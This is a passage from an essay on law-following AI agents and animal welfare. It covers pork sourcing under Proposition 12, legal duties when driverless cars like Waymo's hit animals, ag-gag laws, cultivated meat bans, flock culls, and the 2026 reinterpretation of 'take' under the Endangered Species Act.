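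The main objection to the local-law policy is that businesses can move to wherever the law is lax, and an agent could make this much easier. Suppose a company asks an agent to find the cheapest lawful site for a new farm with 5,000 sows, and crates save $30 per sow each year. The agent would report that building in a state without a crate ban saves $150,000 a year. A human manager might know only two or three states well, or might prefer to stay near home. The agent could compare all fifty in a few minutes, and its duty to obey the law would give it no reason not to.

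Companies can avoid farm rules by relocating in this way more easily than they can avoid sales rules. If Florida bans gestation crates, a company can build its farm in Iowa. But moving the farm would not avoid Proposition 12, because that rule applies to meat sold in California. The company would have to stop selling to Californian customers.

Animal Wellness Action and the Center for a Humane Economy say that more than 45 percent of US pork production already comes from farms without gestation crates, while California and Massachusetts, which has a similar sales rule, make up only 6 percent of the market. The two groups oppose the federal override and use these figures to argue that producers can cope. Judging by these figures, the company's purchasing agent could also meet California's demand by redirecting crate-free pork that used to be sold elsewhere. Some crate-free farms may not give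 each sow the required 24 square feet, so a few might have to make changes, but in principle the company could comply fully without any sows being moved out of crates.

The company could also try to avoid California's law by selling the pork to a wholesaler who collects it in Nevada and drives it to Los Angeles. The company's sale would be legal because it would take place in Nevada, but the wholesaler's resale in California would be illegal. An agent that planned the route for this purpose would be helping the wholesaler break the law. A law-following agent should refuse, just as it should refuse to hire a contractor to beat a pig.

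The agent can move too. If the location of the servers determined the law, a company could transfer its agent to a more permissive country overnight while its pigs stayed where they were. This is a good reason to reject server location as the test. When each statute's own terms decide whether it applies, moving the software doesn't change which laws the agent must follow.

### Following the strictest law

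An agent could instead apply the strictest rule from any of its markets to all of them. It would then buy all 100 tonnes from farms that meet California's standard. More sows would benefit, and the company would gain little by shifting its sales from one market to another. Some companies might prefer this, because keeping two kinds of pork separate costs money and one mislabelled pallet could put crated pork in a Californian shop.

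It can be hard to tell which law is strictest. EU rules normally give an adult sow living in a group 2.25 square metres, or about 24.2 square feet, slightly more than California requires. But the EU still allows farmers to keep a sow in a narrow stall for the first four weeks after mating, and again from a week before the birth. California requires that sows be able to turn around, except during roughly the last five days before the birth and while nursing. An agent that followed the stricter part of each law would give sows the EU's floor space and California's freedom to turn around. Neither legislature enacted that combination, and the supplier in Iowa might have trouble finding anyone to certify it.

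The more serious objection is that this policy imposes one place's law on everyone else. In California, 63 percent of voters supported Proposition 12, but people in Texas, Germany and China have never voted on it. In *Ross*, the pork industry complained that California was governing farms in other states, and part of the reply was that California had regulated only its own market. That complaint would be much more accurate if an agent refused to sell pork produced using crates in Houston because of a Californian law.

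As long as agents differ, an animal advocate could rightly answer that one agent's refusal imposes nothing, since the company can use another agent or order the pork by telephone. But if three developers supplied nearly all purchasing agents and all adopted the strictest-law policy, a few million Californian voters would in effect decide what Texans can buy. The Institute for Law & AI warns that law-following design requires people to be comfortable with choices about how to read the law being carried out automatically and on a large scale. The choice of which place's law to apply seems at least as important as the choice of how to read it.

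The policy would also be hard to limit to animals. If agents everywhere followed the strictest rule on sows, a government could ask why they should not also follow the strictest rule on speech, and an authoritarian state's censorship laws might then apply to users in other countries. Developers could restrict the policy to animal welfare, but they would have to justify that exception by their own values.

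None of these objections applies when a company wants a higher standard. Its managers can tell the agent to buy only crate-free pork for every market, and a law-following agent would do so. The managers would then have made the decision, and they can answer for it to their customers.

### Following a common core

The last policy is to follow only the rules that all the relevant places share. It would avoid imposing one country's law on another, and it would be simple to teach because the agent would learn one short list instead of a separate code for each market.

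For the pork order, that list would be almost empty. California, Texas and Germany all forbid at least some cruelty to farm animals, but mainland China has no general law against it, so a core that required every country's agreement would leave out even those bans. The agent would also send crated pork to California, since the other three markets allow its sale, and the company would break Californian law again. No legislature would accept an agent that ignored its laws because other countries had not passed them.

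A common core is more useful as an addition to local law. The agent would obey every law that applies, and would also refuse to do a few things that almost every legal system forbids, even where no local law forbids them. If the employee in Shanghai asked it to hire workers to beat pigs into a truck because that was faster, it would refuse, although no general cruelty law there required it to.

Someone would still have to write the list. Kolt and colleagues suggest that where national laws are unjust, AI systems could follow the universal human rights in international law. There is no equivalent global treaty on animal welfare. The nearest thing is probably the code of the World Organisation for Animal Health, whose members include China, the United States and every EU country. The code covers transport, slaughter and pig farming, but its welfare standards are only recommendations. Under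 the code, pregnant sows should preferably live in groups, and a farmer with 5,000 crates could read "preferably" as permission to keep using them.

A short list based on widely shared cruelty laws would therefore protect animals from beatings and starvation but not from crates. It would also go beyond the law wherever local law doesn't address such cruelty, which makes it a limited form of value-alignment. Supporters of law-following AI might object to that on principle. In practice, it would be hard to describe an agent's refusal to arrange the beating of pigs as forcing one country's morality on another, and the agent would still leave almost every question about how farmers house their animals to the people who live under the law.

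## Driverless cars that hit animals

Traffic law assumes that a person is driving, but driverless taxis are already on the road. Waymo, the largest American operator, carries passengers without a safety driver in at least half a dozen cities. When one of its cars hits an animal, there may be no driver to stop, look for the owner or call a vet.

### The death of KitKat

KitKat was a tabby cat who lived at Randa's Market, a liquor store in San Francisco's Mission District. A Waymo car ran over him outside the store at about 11:40 p.m. on October 27, 2025, according to Mission Local's *Waymo confirms its car killed KitKat, Mission bodega cat* (2025). The company sent its sympathies and promised to donate to a local animal rights group, but did not say which group or how much. ABC7 News' *SF Mission neighbors mourn bodega cat allegedly killed by Waymo* (2025) reports that, according to a Waymo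 spokesperson, the car had stopped for passengers and KitKat darted under it as it pulled away.

A video of the death came out that December. The OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Animal Deaths and Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a system that failed to detect the cat under the car and drove off. This differs slightly from Waymo's account, and the difference matters because few human drivers could have saved a cat that ran under a moving car. If KitKat was already under the car before it moved, a driver who had seen him go there would have waited, and a sensor beneath the car might have detected him.

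Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission on the city's Board of Supervisors, called for a "Justice for KitKat" rally. She wanted legislation letting local voters decide whether robotaxis may operate in their area, according to KQED's *San Francisco Supervisor Calls for Robotaxi Reform After Waymo Kills Neighborhood Cat*. A 2024 state bill that would have let cities regulate the cars had failed. Both proposals concerned who controls robotaxis, and neither seems to have addressed how a car should respond to a cat.

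A week after KitKat's death, another Waymo hit a small unleashed dog, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Elon Musk later called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update meant to detect animals at night (Price 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*). Musk sells a competing robotaxi, and two incidents can't show whether driverless cars hit more animals than human drivers do. A fair comparison would need the number of animals each hits per mile, and human drivers probably don't report most of the animals they hit.

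### What a human driver must do

The New York State Senate's *Leaving scene of injury to certain animals without reporting* gives the text of section 601 of the state's Vehicle and Traffic Law, which applies to anyone operating a motor vehicle that strikes and injures a horse, dog, cat or "animal classified as cattle". That person must stop, try to find the owner or a police officer, take reasonable steps to get the animal the attention it needs, and report the collision. The maximum fine for a first offence is $100, or $150 if the animal is a guide, hearing or service dog at work.

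In Great Britain, section 170 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* requires less of the driver, who must stop and give a name, address and vehicle details to anyone with reasonable grounds for asking. A driver who doesn't give a name and address must report the accident to the police within 24 hours. The section doesn't require the driver to help the animal. The animals it covers are horses, cattle, asses, mules, sheep, pigs, goats and dogs.

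A driver who hit KitKat in Manhattan would therefore have had to stop and look for his owner, but one who hit him in Manchester could have driven on without breaking section 170. Neither list includes deer or foxes. In a poll of 13,481 people for The AA's *Reporting animal collisions 2025* (2025), a quarter wrongly thought the British list included cats and 49 percent wrongly thought it included deer. Adding cats would be easy. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Road Traffic (Amendment) Bill 2021* (2021) proposed a list of the same eight kinds of animal as the British one, plus cats.

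These rules apply only after the collision. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3459* (2025) would also require motorists to take care to avoid hitting domestic or companion animals.

### Duties without a driver

New York's section 601 places the duty on "any person operating a motor vehicle", and British law places it on "the driver". A company is a legal person, and a court might hold that it operates its robotaxis. But section 601 also requires the operator to show a driving licence and give a home address, so its drafters clearly had a human in mind. Legislators have since added rules for ride-hailing drivers, who must disclose whether they were logged in to the app, but the section doesn't mention driverless cars.

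The table assumes that the duties do apply to a driverless taxi and the company behind it.

| Duty | New York | Great Britain | Could a driverless taxi and its company do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the car detects the collision |
| Look for the owner or an officer | Yes | No | Partly, if remote staff can speak to people nearby |
| Get the animal attention | Yes | No | Staff can call a vet, but the car can't pick up a cat |
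| Give a name and address | Yes | If someone with good reason asks | Yes, the company's |
| Show a driving licence | Yes | No | No |
| Report the collision | Yes, promptly | If the driver has not given a name and address | Yes, through staff |

A company could do some of this better than a person. It may have video and an exact location, and its staff have less reason to panic or flee. The car could also stay where it is with its lights on, to shield an injured dog from traffic. But all of this depends on the car noticing that it has hit something, which a human driver might do by feeling a bump or hearing someone shout.

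The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales considered these duties in a 2022 report on automated vehicles. They treated stopping as part of driving, so the vehicle would have to do it. A person in the car who was able to take control would still have to exchange details and report the accident.

Some people who commented on the plan thought it unfair to punish someone who hadn't noticed a collision. The commissions replied that the courts already allow for this, because drivers are not guilty if they can prove they didn't know about the accident. That is fair to a passenger who was reading, but it means a dog's owner may never hear from anyone unless the car alerts the passenger. The commissions also called section 170 increasingly outdated and urged the government to review it.

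### California's notices of noncompliance

Until recently, California police had no good way to cite a driverless car for breaking a traffic rule, because there was no driver to cite. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes regulations the department adopted in April 2026. Since July 1, they have allowed police to issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer when its car commits a moving violation.

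The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). For a company with thousands of cars, these penalties are a much greater threat than a $100 fine.

The notices probably do little for animals, however. A moving violation is usually an offence such as speeding or running a red light. Running over an undetected cat while pulling away may not be one, and failing to look for the cat's owner almost certainly isn't. The regulators made companies responsible for how their cars drive, but they don't seem to have given them a human driver's duties towards an injured animal.

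Another of the new rules could help animals, though that is not its purpose. It requires companies to give first responders a two-way link to their staff and to answer within 30 seconds. A police officer who found an injured dog beside a stopped robotaxi could use the link to ask what had happened.

### Britain's imaginary driver

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if, while driving itself, it does anything that would be an offence if a person were in control. California's law on frontier AI also takes this fictive approach, but for only four offences.

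The Act also deals with the mental state element, by assuming that nobody can prove anything about the imaginary driver's mind. This rules out deliberate cruelty, because a prosecutor would have to prove intent. It also removes a defence that human drivers have when they hit a dog and drive on, which is to prove that they didn't know about the accident. Read literally, the Act therefore makes driving on an infraction even if the car's sensors missed the dog. Driving on after hitting a cat is not an infraction under section 170, because the 1988 list still leaves out cats.

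Three different parties may have to answer for what happens:

- The authorised self-driving entity is the company responsible for how the car drives. The government can order it to prevent similar infractions, compensate people or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.
- The user-in-charge is a person in the car who could take control. This person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but otherwise counts as its driver. The duty to report an injured dog would therefore probably stay with the user-in-charge.
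- A licensed operator oversees journeys without a user-in-charge. It will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way.

Whether an operator must deal with an injured dog depends on regulations that the government is still developing. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives breakdowns as an example of the incidents an operator should handle. Failing to report an injured dog to the police within 24 hours is hardly something the vehicle "does", so unless the regulations give this duty to the operator, it may belong to nobody. According to Carrilho, a writer for Net Zero Compare, the government aims to implement the Act fully in 2027, so there is still time to include animals in the regulations.

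The Act mostly protects people. Compensation is for "users of roads", so a woman whose dog was killed while they were out walking might recover her vet's bill, but nobody would receive anything for a stray. The government must publish safety principles designed to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It must first consult organisations that represent vehicle businesses, road users and road safety. Animal charities can respond, but the Act doesn't require the government to consult them.

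Parliament did this without making the car a legal actor. It avoided the gap in employers' liability that worries O'Keefe by defining a hypothetical offence and making a company answer for it. This is easier for cars than it would be for AI agents in general. Driving already has a detailed code of offences, and each authorised car will have a named company responsible for it, while an agent that does varied tasks, such as booking vets and buying pork, may have neither.

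### What the car brakes for

A sensor under the car might have saved KitKat, as might software that waits when an animal disappears from view nearby. A duty to stop after a collision would not have, however well drafted. Engineers choose sensors and software for a whole fleet at once, whereas each human driver decides separately whether to brake for a squirrel.

Suppose each of a company's 3,000 cars meets an animal in the road twice a week. That makes 312,000 encounters a year. A software change that avoided a collision in an additional 1 percent of these encounters would spare 3,120 animals a year, probably far more than a rule about reporting injured dogs would.

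Sudden braking can hurt passengers or cause the car behind to crash, and a careful driver wouldn't brake hard for a mouse on a motorway. But companies have a lot of discretion over how their cars respond to animals between the size of a mouse and a large dog, and New York's $100 fine gives them little reason to favour the animal. Bad publicity about a popular cat may give them a stronger reason.

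Reporting rules could even discourage companies from making their cars brake for small animals. California now collects data on hard braking as a measure of safety. A car that brakes hard for a cat adds to that count, so if collision reports left out small animals, a company's record could look better when its cars ran them over than when they braked. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to record every animal their cars are known to have hit, whatever its species, and to publish the number per million miles. This would also provide half of the comparison that Musk's remark lacked.

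The species lists matter less for designing a car than for deciding a court case. It would be simpler for engineers to have a car stop and alert staff whenever it hits anything cat-sized or larger than to program it to stop after hitting a cat in New York but not in Britain. The car would then meet the duty to stop in both places, and would also stop for many animals that neither law covers.

Law-following AI would be most useful after a collision. A car's driving system mainly follows rules and patterns that its developers built in, and has little time to consult a statute before braking. But an AI agent at the company's incident desk could look up the local law, call the police and find an emergency vet within a minute of the alert. Section 601 would give the agent a reason to do all of this for a cat in New York, but section 170 would give it no reason to do any of it for a cat in Britain,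 so the company would have to tell it to call the vet.

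## Laws that work against animals, and laws that change

British traffic law only fails to protect an injured cat, but some laws work against animals more directly. Some restrict undercover investigations on farms, others ban the sale of a substitute for slaughtered meat, and others require farmers to kill whole flocks. A law-following agent has to follow these laws too. A developer could leave them out, but it would then be choosing laws according to its own view of animals, which is value-alignment.

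### An undercover investigation in Iowa

The Pennsylvania dairy case began with a charity's undercover worker. Several states have tried to stop such investigations with what critics call "ag-gag" laws. Colwell (2026) discusses these laws in the context of the animal rights movement's history of undercover work. The laws vary, but they generally make it a crime to enter a farm under false pretences (Glenn, JoLee and Zimmer, 2025, *A State-By-State Guide to “Ag-Gag” Legislation*). The ASPCA's *What Is Ag-Gag Legislation?* lists six states with such laws and five other laws that courts have struck down.

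Suppose a charity investigating a pig farm in Iowa asks an AI agent to write a job application that hides the applicant's link to the charity, and to plan how a volunteer could climb the fence at night and install a camera. A law-following agent would refuse both requests. Courts have struck down some of Iowa's restrictions on such investigations, but using deception to get into a livestock facility can still be a crime there. According to RFD-TV's *Iowa’s Ag-Gag law was upheld and bans trespassers from using cameras*, a federal judge also upheld the state's ban on trespassers using cameras, calling it a targeted way to protect property rights.

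The AI could still search inspection records for the charity, find former employees willing to talk, help a current employee write a complaint to the sheriff, or draft a bill to repeal the law.

The animal rights group PETA wanted to investigate university testing laboratories but feared prosecution under a 2015 North Carolina law. A federal appeals court ruled for PETA in February 2023, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place in October, according to First Amendment Watch's *Ag-Gag Laws Face the First Amendment*. The ruling protects newsgathering, but the statute's wording has not changed, so an agent that read only the statute would refuse newsgathering work that the ruling protects.

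The New Lede's *How "ag-gag" laws harm animals, workers, consumers and the environment* (2026) argues that these laws keep potential abuse hidden. If so, an AI agent that obeys them makes cruelty statutes harder to enforce, because prosecutors can't act on abuse they don't know about. A human investigator might decide to film anyway and risk being convicted. Anthropic's constitution leaves a little room for this kind of conscience, but a strictly law-following agent would have to obey the law.

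### Selling cultivated meat in Florida

Cultivated meat is grown in tanks from animal cells, so nobody has to slaughter an animal to produce it. In 2023, two companies received federal permission to sell cultivated chicken. Florida banned the sale of cultivated meat the next year, and six more states had done the same by the end of 2025, though the bans in Indiana and Texas run only until 2027.

A Californian producer asks its agent to find restaurants for its chicken in all fifty states. The agent should leave out Florida, where selling the product is a misdemeanour. Giving away free samples there would also be illegal, because Florida bans distribution too. The agent could sell in states without a ban, and it could help the producer challenge the bans in court, as the company Upside Foods has done in Florida. Before the Texas ban is due to expire, the agent should check whether the legislature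 has extended it.

Florida's ban and California's Proposition 12 both prohibit the sale of certain products because of how they are made. An agent that withholds pork produced using crates from Los Angeles to comply with the law has no legal reason to treat cultivated chicken in Miami differently. People who like one of these laws usually dislike the other. If a developer told its agents to obey Proposition 12 and ignore Florida's ban, the pork industry could fairly ask why the agents should not do the reverse.

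### An order to kill the flock

On December 31, 2024, Canada's food inspection agency ordered a farm in British Columbia to kill its ostriches because two dead birds had tested positive for avian flu. The owners argued that the surviving birds had recovered and were valuable for research. Courts paused the order several times while the owners appealed. In November 2025, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case, and marksmen shot more than 300 birds.

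An AI agent running that farm would have had to adjust to each court decision. While the order was suspended, it should have kept feeding the ostriches and kept them in quarantine. Once the last appeal failed, it should have refused any instruction to hide birds from the inspectors or truck the healthiest to a neighbour. If the owners had told it to comply, it would have arranged for marksmen to shoot the birds.

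It is less clear what the agent should do if the owners tell it to do nothing. Canadian law lets the government order an owner, or anyone else who has the care or control of the animals, to kill them. A human farm manager could therefore receive such an order, and under the fictive approach the agent might have to act on it. But software should not start killing a flock against the owner's wishes because of how it interpreted a government letter. The inspectors can kill the animals themselves, and the agent obeys the law well enough if it does not obstruct them.

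Culls kill some animals but can protect others. Avian flu kills most of the chickens it infects, often painfully, and killing one flock quickly may save ten others. The case for culling was weaker for ostriches that seemed to have recovered, but an AI agent would be a poor judge of that, and three levels of court had declined to overrule the inspectors.

The law leaves more choice about how to kill the animals. As a last resort, US officials have let farms kill infected flocks by shutting off the ventilation and heating the barn. This is close to what the agent in the Pennsylvania barn should refuse to do to save $40 a night. EU law requires people who carry out a cull to spare animals avoidable pain, with exceptions where this would endanger human health or significantly slow the eradication of a disease. An agent that merely follows the law would use heat wherever it is cheapest and officials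 allow it. It would need an instruction from the farmer, or some values of its own, to choose gas or a bolt gun instead.

### The memorandum of September 14

The Endangered Species Act forbids people to "take" protected animals, meaning to harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture or collect them. Congress has not changed this definition recently, but the government has changed its interpretation.

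From 1975 the US Fish and Wildlife Service counted some habitat damage as "harm" under the Endangered Species Act. In 1981 it narrowed this to damage that actually kills or injures wildlife. The Supreme Court upheld that definition in *Sweet Home* (1995) under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that only acts aimed intentionally at a particular animal count as taking it. The Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024. In July 2026, after receiving about 358,000 public comments, the wildlife and fisheries agencies adopted Scalia's reasoning and repealed the definition (*Rescinding the Definition of "Harm" Under the Endangered Species Act*, Federal Register, 2026). The repeal took effect on September 14.

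On the same day Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, sent staff a memorandum that goes further by applying Scalia's test to all ten verbs, so that even killing an animal is not a "take" unless the act is directed at it. Nesvik told staff to look for four things: an affirmative act, an intention to act on an animal, a direct and immediate effect, and a particular animal, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026), a statement by a conservation group that opposes the memo. His examples include a ship that hits a whale by accident and a logger who fells a tree for timber while bats are in it. In his view neither is a take, because neither act is directed at an animal.

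Nesvik separates this intention from the mental state that a criminal conviction requires. That mental state concerns "the animal's biological identity", according to the memo as quoted in *USFWS clarifies ESA ‘take’ interpretation* (Fortozo, 2026). A hunter who shoots a protected animal has aimed at it, but may still have a defence based on what species the hunter believed it was. The logger doesn't need a defence, because on this reading there was no take.

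The US Fish and Wildlife Service used to hold people liable even for accidental harm to animals such as grizzly bears and manatees, according to ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026). The Interior Department replied that the Endangered Species Act still prohibits acts such as killing and trapping, which is true when the harm is deliberate, as in poaching. Dan Ashe, who led the service under President Obama, called the memo "a huge loophole" that covers even predictable deaths.

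The difference matters a great deal for AI agents because if they kill wildlife, it will nearly always be as a side effect of another task, such as planning shipping routes to save fuel or scheduling logging for timber. Under Nesvik's reading, the ban does not cover side effects.

### What a logging agent should do

An agent schedules felling for a timber company in Oregon. Its drone survey shows a spotted owl's nest in a tree due to come down on Tuesday. The chicks cannot fly yet and would die.

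If the agent treats the government's current reading as the law, it cuts down the tree. If it interprets the statute itself, it finds good arguments on both sides. "Hunt", "shoot" and "trap" all describe acts aimed at animals, which supports Scalia. But the Act also allows permits for taking that is "incidental to", and not the purpose of, a lawful activity, and these permits would have little use if every take had to be deliberate. The agencies answer that a crew fishing for one species may inevitably catch another. This would give the permits a use, but the crew's nets were not aimed at the protected fish either.

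The memo may also conflict with the service's own regulations. The July rule repealed only the definition of "harm". The definition of "harass", as quoted in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Rescission of the 2018 Principal Deputy Director Memorandum* (2024), includes negligent acts and omissions that are likely to injure wildlife. If that definition is still in force, a take does not require an affirmative act or an intention to reach the animal.

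The courts are harder to predict here than they were on tail docking. In *Sweet Home*, the majority endorsed the view that "take" covers "far more than the deliberate actions of hunters and trappers". But the agencies argue that the Court only found the old definition permissible, and a Court that has since abandoned *Chevron* may prefer Scalia's view. Conservation groups added claims against the memo to an existing lawsuit on October 1 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Legal Filing Challenges Trump Move to OK Killing of Endangered Wildlife*, 2026). Twenty-one attorneys general have sued over the July rule, and the Justice Department has asked courts in California and South Carolina to decide four cases quickly (Fortozo, *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the memo.

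The owls are better protected than the Danish pigs in this respect, because the Endangered Species Act lets private citizens sue the company to stop a violation even if the government never brings a case.

The agent should tell the company that the felling is legally doubtful and propose leaving the tree until the chicks have left the nest. This would delay work on one tree by a few weeks. If the whole site were full of nests and the company wanted to rely on the memo, the right response would depend on how much legal risk the agent may take, which O'Keefe and colleagues leave open. A company that follows a government's published view of the law is hardly acting like a criminal, but the memo is an instruction to the service's staff, and an agent should not give it the same weight as an Act of Congress.

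### One update, many agents

Official readings of a law can change back. In 2018 the same service told its staff that "harass" covered only acts meant to create a risk of injury. A federal court rejected that approach in 2023, in a case about oil development and polar bears, and the service withdrew the memo in 2024. The reading of the Migratory Bird Treaty Act has also moved back and forth. In 2017 the Interior Department concluded that the act forbids accidental killing, then reached the opposite conclusion in an opinion later that year. Mondaq's *US Fish and Wildlife Service Proposes to Rescind the Regulatory Definition* notes that the department revived the later opinion in April 2025.

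Human foresters respond to such changes slowly and unevenly. Some never hear of them, some keep to the habits they learned, and a few would refuse to fell a tree with an owl in it even if the law allowed it. AI agents could all respond on the same day, because one edited entry in a shared legal database, like the one Kolt and colleagues suggest, would reach every agent that relies on it.

Suppose agents schedule felling for 400 timber operations, and each operation leaves ten occupied trees standing every month. If the entry on "take" changes overnight, 4,000 trees a month lose their protection. If a court rejects the memo after six months and the entry changes back, the operations may already have felled 24,000 trees.

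An update could also help animals. If a court ruled that docking tails under a standing order is illegal, every AI agent on a farm in the EU could act on the ruling the next day, whereas persuading farmers one at a time has failed for thirty years. However, mistakes that harm animals are harder to reverse than mistakes that protect them. A company that wrongly spares a tree can usually fell it later, but it can't bring back the owls killed by felling it.

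Developers could allow for this by having a lawyer check any update that removes a protection before agents act on it, particularly when the update rests on a memo rather than a statute or judgment. A delay of a few weeks would be easy to justify, but a delay of years would mean the developer had replaced the government's view of the law with its own.

Another reason O'Keefe and colleagues want this check is that they hope law-following agents will restrain officials who act illegally. Agents that adopt each official's latest reading of a statute could not do that, because an official who wanted to break the law could reinterpret it first.

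### Laws made without the animals

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a democracy the law is an especially attractive standard for AI, because democratically enacted laws are legitimate. This is one reason an agent that follows the law might be better than one that acts on good values of its own, even though the law can permit so much harm to animals. People disagree deeply about morality, and a company that gives its agents moral limits applies its own answers to millions of users who never chose them. A legislature also imposes its answers on people who disagree, but those people could vote, and they can campaign for repeal or go to court.

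Animals cannot do any of this. Every voter in a referendum on sow crates is human, and most of them eat pork. A farmer who loses such a vote at least took part in it, while the sow lives with the result without having had a say. Democratic approval therefore gives the farmer a reason to accept the law, but it is hard to see how it could justify to the sow what the law allows. Young children and future generations cannot vote either, but children will one day vote themselves, and they have parents who vote now.

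A defender of law-alignment can answer that legitimacy concerns the people whom the law commands. When an agent tells a farmer that it will not dock tails, the farmer is the one who needs a reason to accept this, and "your parliament decided this" is a better reason than "a software company in San Francisco decided this". This seems right, but it only explains why an agent may enforce existing protections, not why it should help with everything the law allows. It also doesn't extend easily to countries where farmers have no real vote.

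A better reply is that animals haven't consented to a company's values either, so it makes more sense to ask which method of alignment their human advocates can correct. Advocates can change the law openly. They won Proposition 12 at the ballot box and defeated New Jersey's exemption for routine practices in court. Both times, opponents could see what was happening and respond, and the result bound every farm or shop that the law covered. The European initiative against cages was just as public, but it could only ask the Commission to propose a law, and no ban has followed.

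Company values are easier to change than laws, so protections for animals are also easier to lose. A few employees could add a sentence about farm animals to a model's instructions in an afternoon, and the next team could delete it after a complaint from a large customer. Advocates outside the company might not learn of either decision. Companies can publish the documents that set out these values, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but outsiders still have no vote and no right of appeal.

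The law's openness to change also has limits. Voters need to know what happens on farms before they can object to it, and ag-gag laws restrict one of the main ways of finding out. An agent that follows such a law helps close the process that is supposed to make law-following fair to animals. The pork industry can also afford to send 150 producers to Washington. Advocates sometimes win, but the contest is uneven, and a system that always supports current law favors whoever won most recently.

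The argument from legitimacy is therefore much stronger against replacing the law with a company's values than against adding those values to it. If an agent obeyed every statute and also told a farmer that a lawful practice would hurt the pigs, it would not override any legislature, and the farmer could ignore the warning.

### Whether today's laws will last

Some people who study AI and animal advocacy expect AI to transform the economy within about a decade, and they disagree about how much of today's law would survive. One view is that most institutions would change beyond recognition, but parts of US law are unusually likely to last. In that case, a badly written rule could keep animal farming going after everyone has lost interest in meat.

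People who hold this view point to the US Department of Agriculture's purchases of surplus farm products that producers can't otherwise sell. Imagine that by 2045 cheap substitutes have replaced pork, but a law still requires the department to buy whatever pork remains unsold. Human officials would probably find this absurd and delay the purchases or ask Congress to end them. A law-following agent would place the orders every month, and other agents would run the barns that filled them. An international agreement requiring "historical practices" to continue could similarly prolong farming or hunting.

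Officials now have considerable discretion over surplus purchases, so the law would have to become stricter before it had this result. A law-following agent would also stop applying the law as soon as Congress repealed it, because O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to track legal changes. The agents would therefore not lock the practice in themselves. But if nobody repealed the law, it might no longer fade away through neglect, as many outdated laws do when the people who should apply them lose interest.

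Expiry dates would help with laws that work against animals. Texas's ban on cultivated meat ends in 2027 unless legislators renew it, and a subsidy could end the same way. But expiry dates on cruelty statutes would be a bad idea, since those laws would then need a new majority every few years.

The opposing view is that all this assumes a future too much like the present. Either AI progress slows down and ordinary politics continues, or AI becomes far more capable than people and changes everything, including government. On this view, a world where machines can do all human work but the farm lobby still controls a committee in Congress would not last. An AI able to build self-replicating machines could make meat without animals for almost nothing. It is also unclear who would still make laws, or whether anyone could make the AI obey them.

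Some animal advocates disagree, particularly about cultivated meat. They argue that lobbying produced the bans on it, that advanced AI would not obviously remove the lobby, and that a cheaper product might provoke even more resistance. They conclude that the movement will still need campaigners and people who understand policy. The sceptics answer that an AI with general intelligence would also be better at campaigning and policy than the people it replaced.

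Other advocates accept that their movement underrates how strange the future could be, but doubt that it should do much differently now. Research on such a different world may not produce usable advice, and AI progress could still stall. Even those who worry about lock-in know of few specific laws to campaign against yet, and they recommend heavily discounting any work that would take more than ten years to help animals.

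The sceptics are probably right that nobody can predict which statutes a superhuman AI would respect. But the dispute is mostly about the 2040s, and a pig raised for meat lives for about six months. Several generations of pigs will be raised under today's statutes before anyone learns who was right. For those pigs, it matters more whether the agent running the barn obeys the cruelty law now, and whether advocates can improve that law while legislatures still decide what it says.
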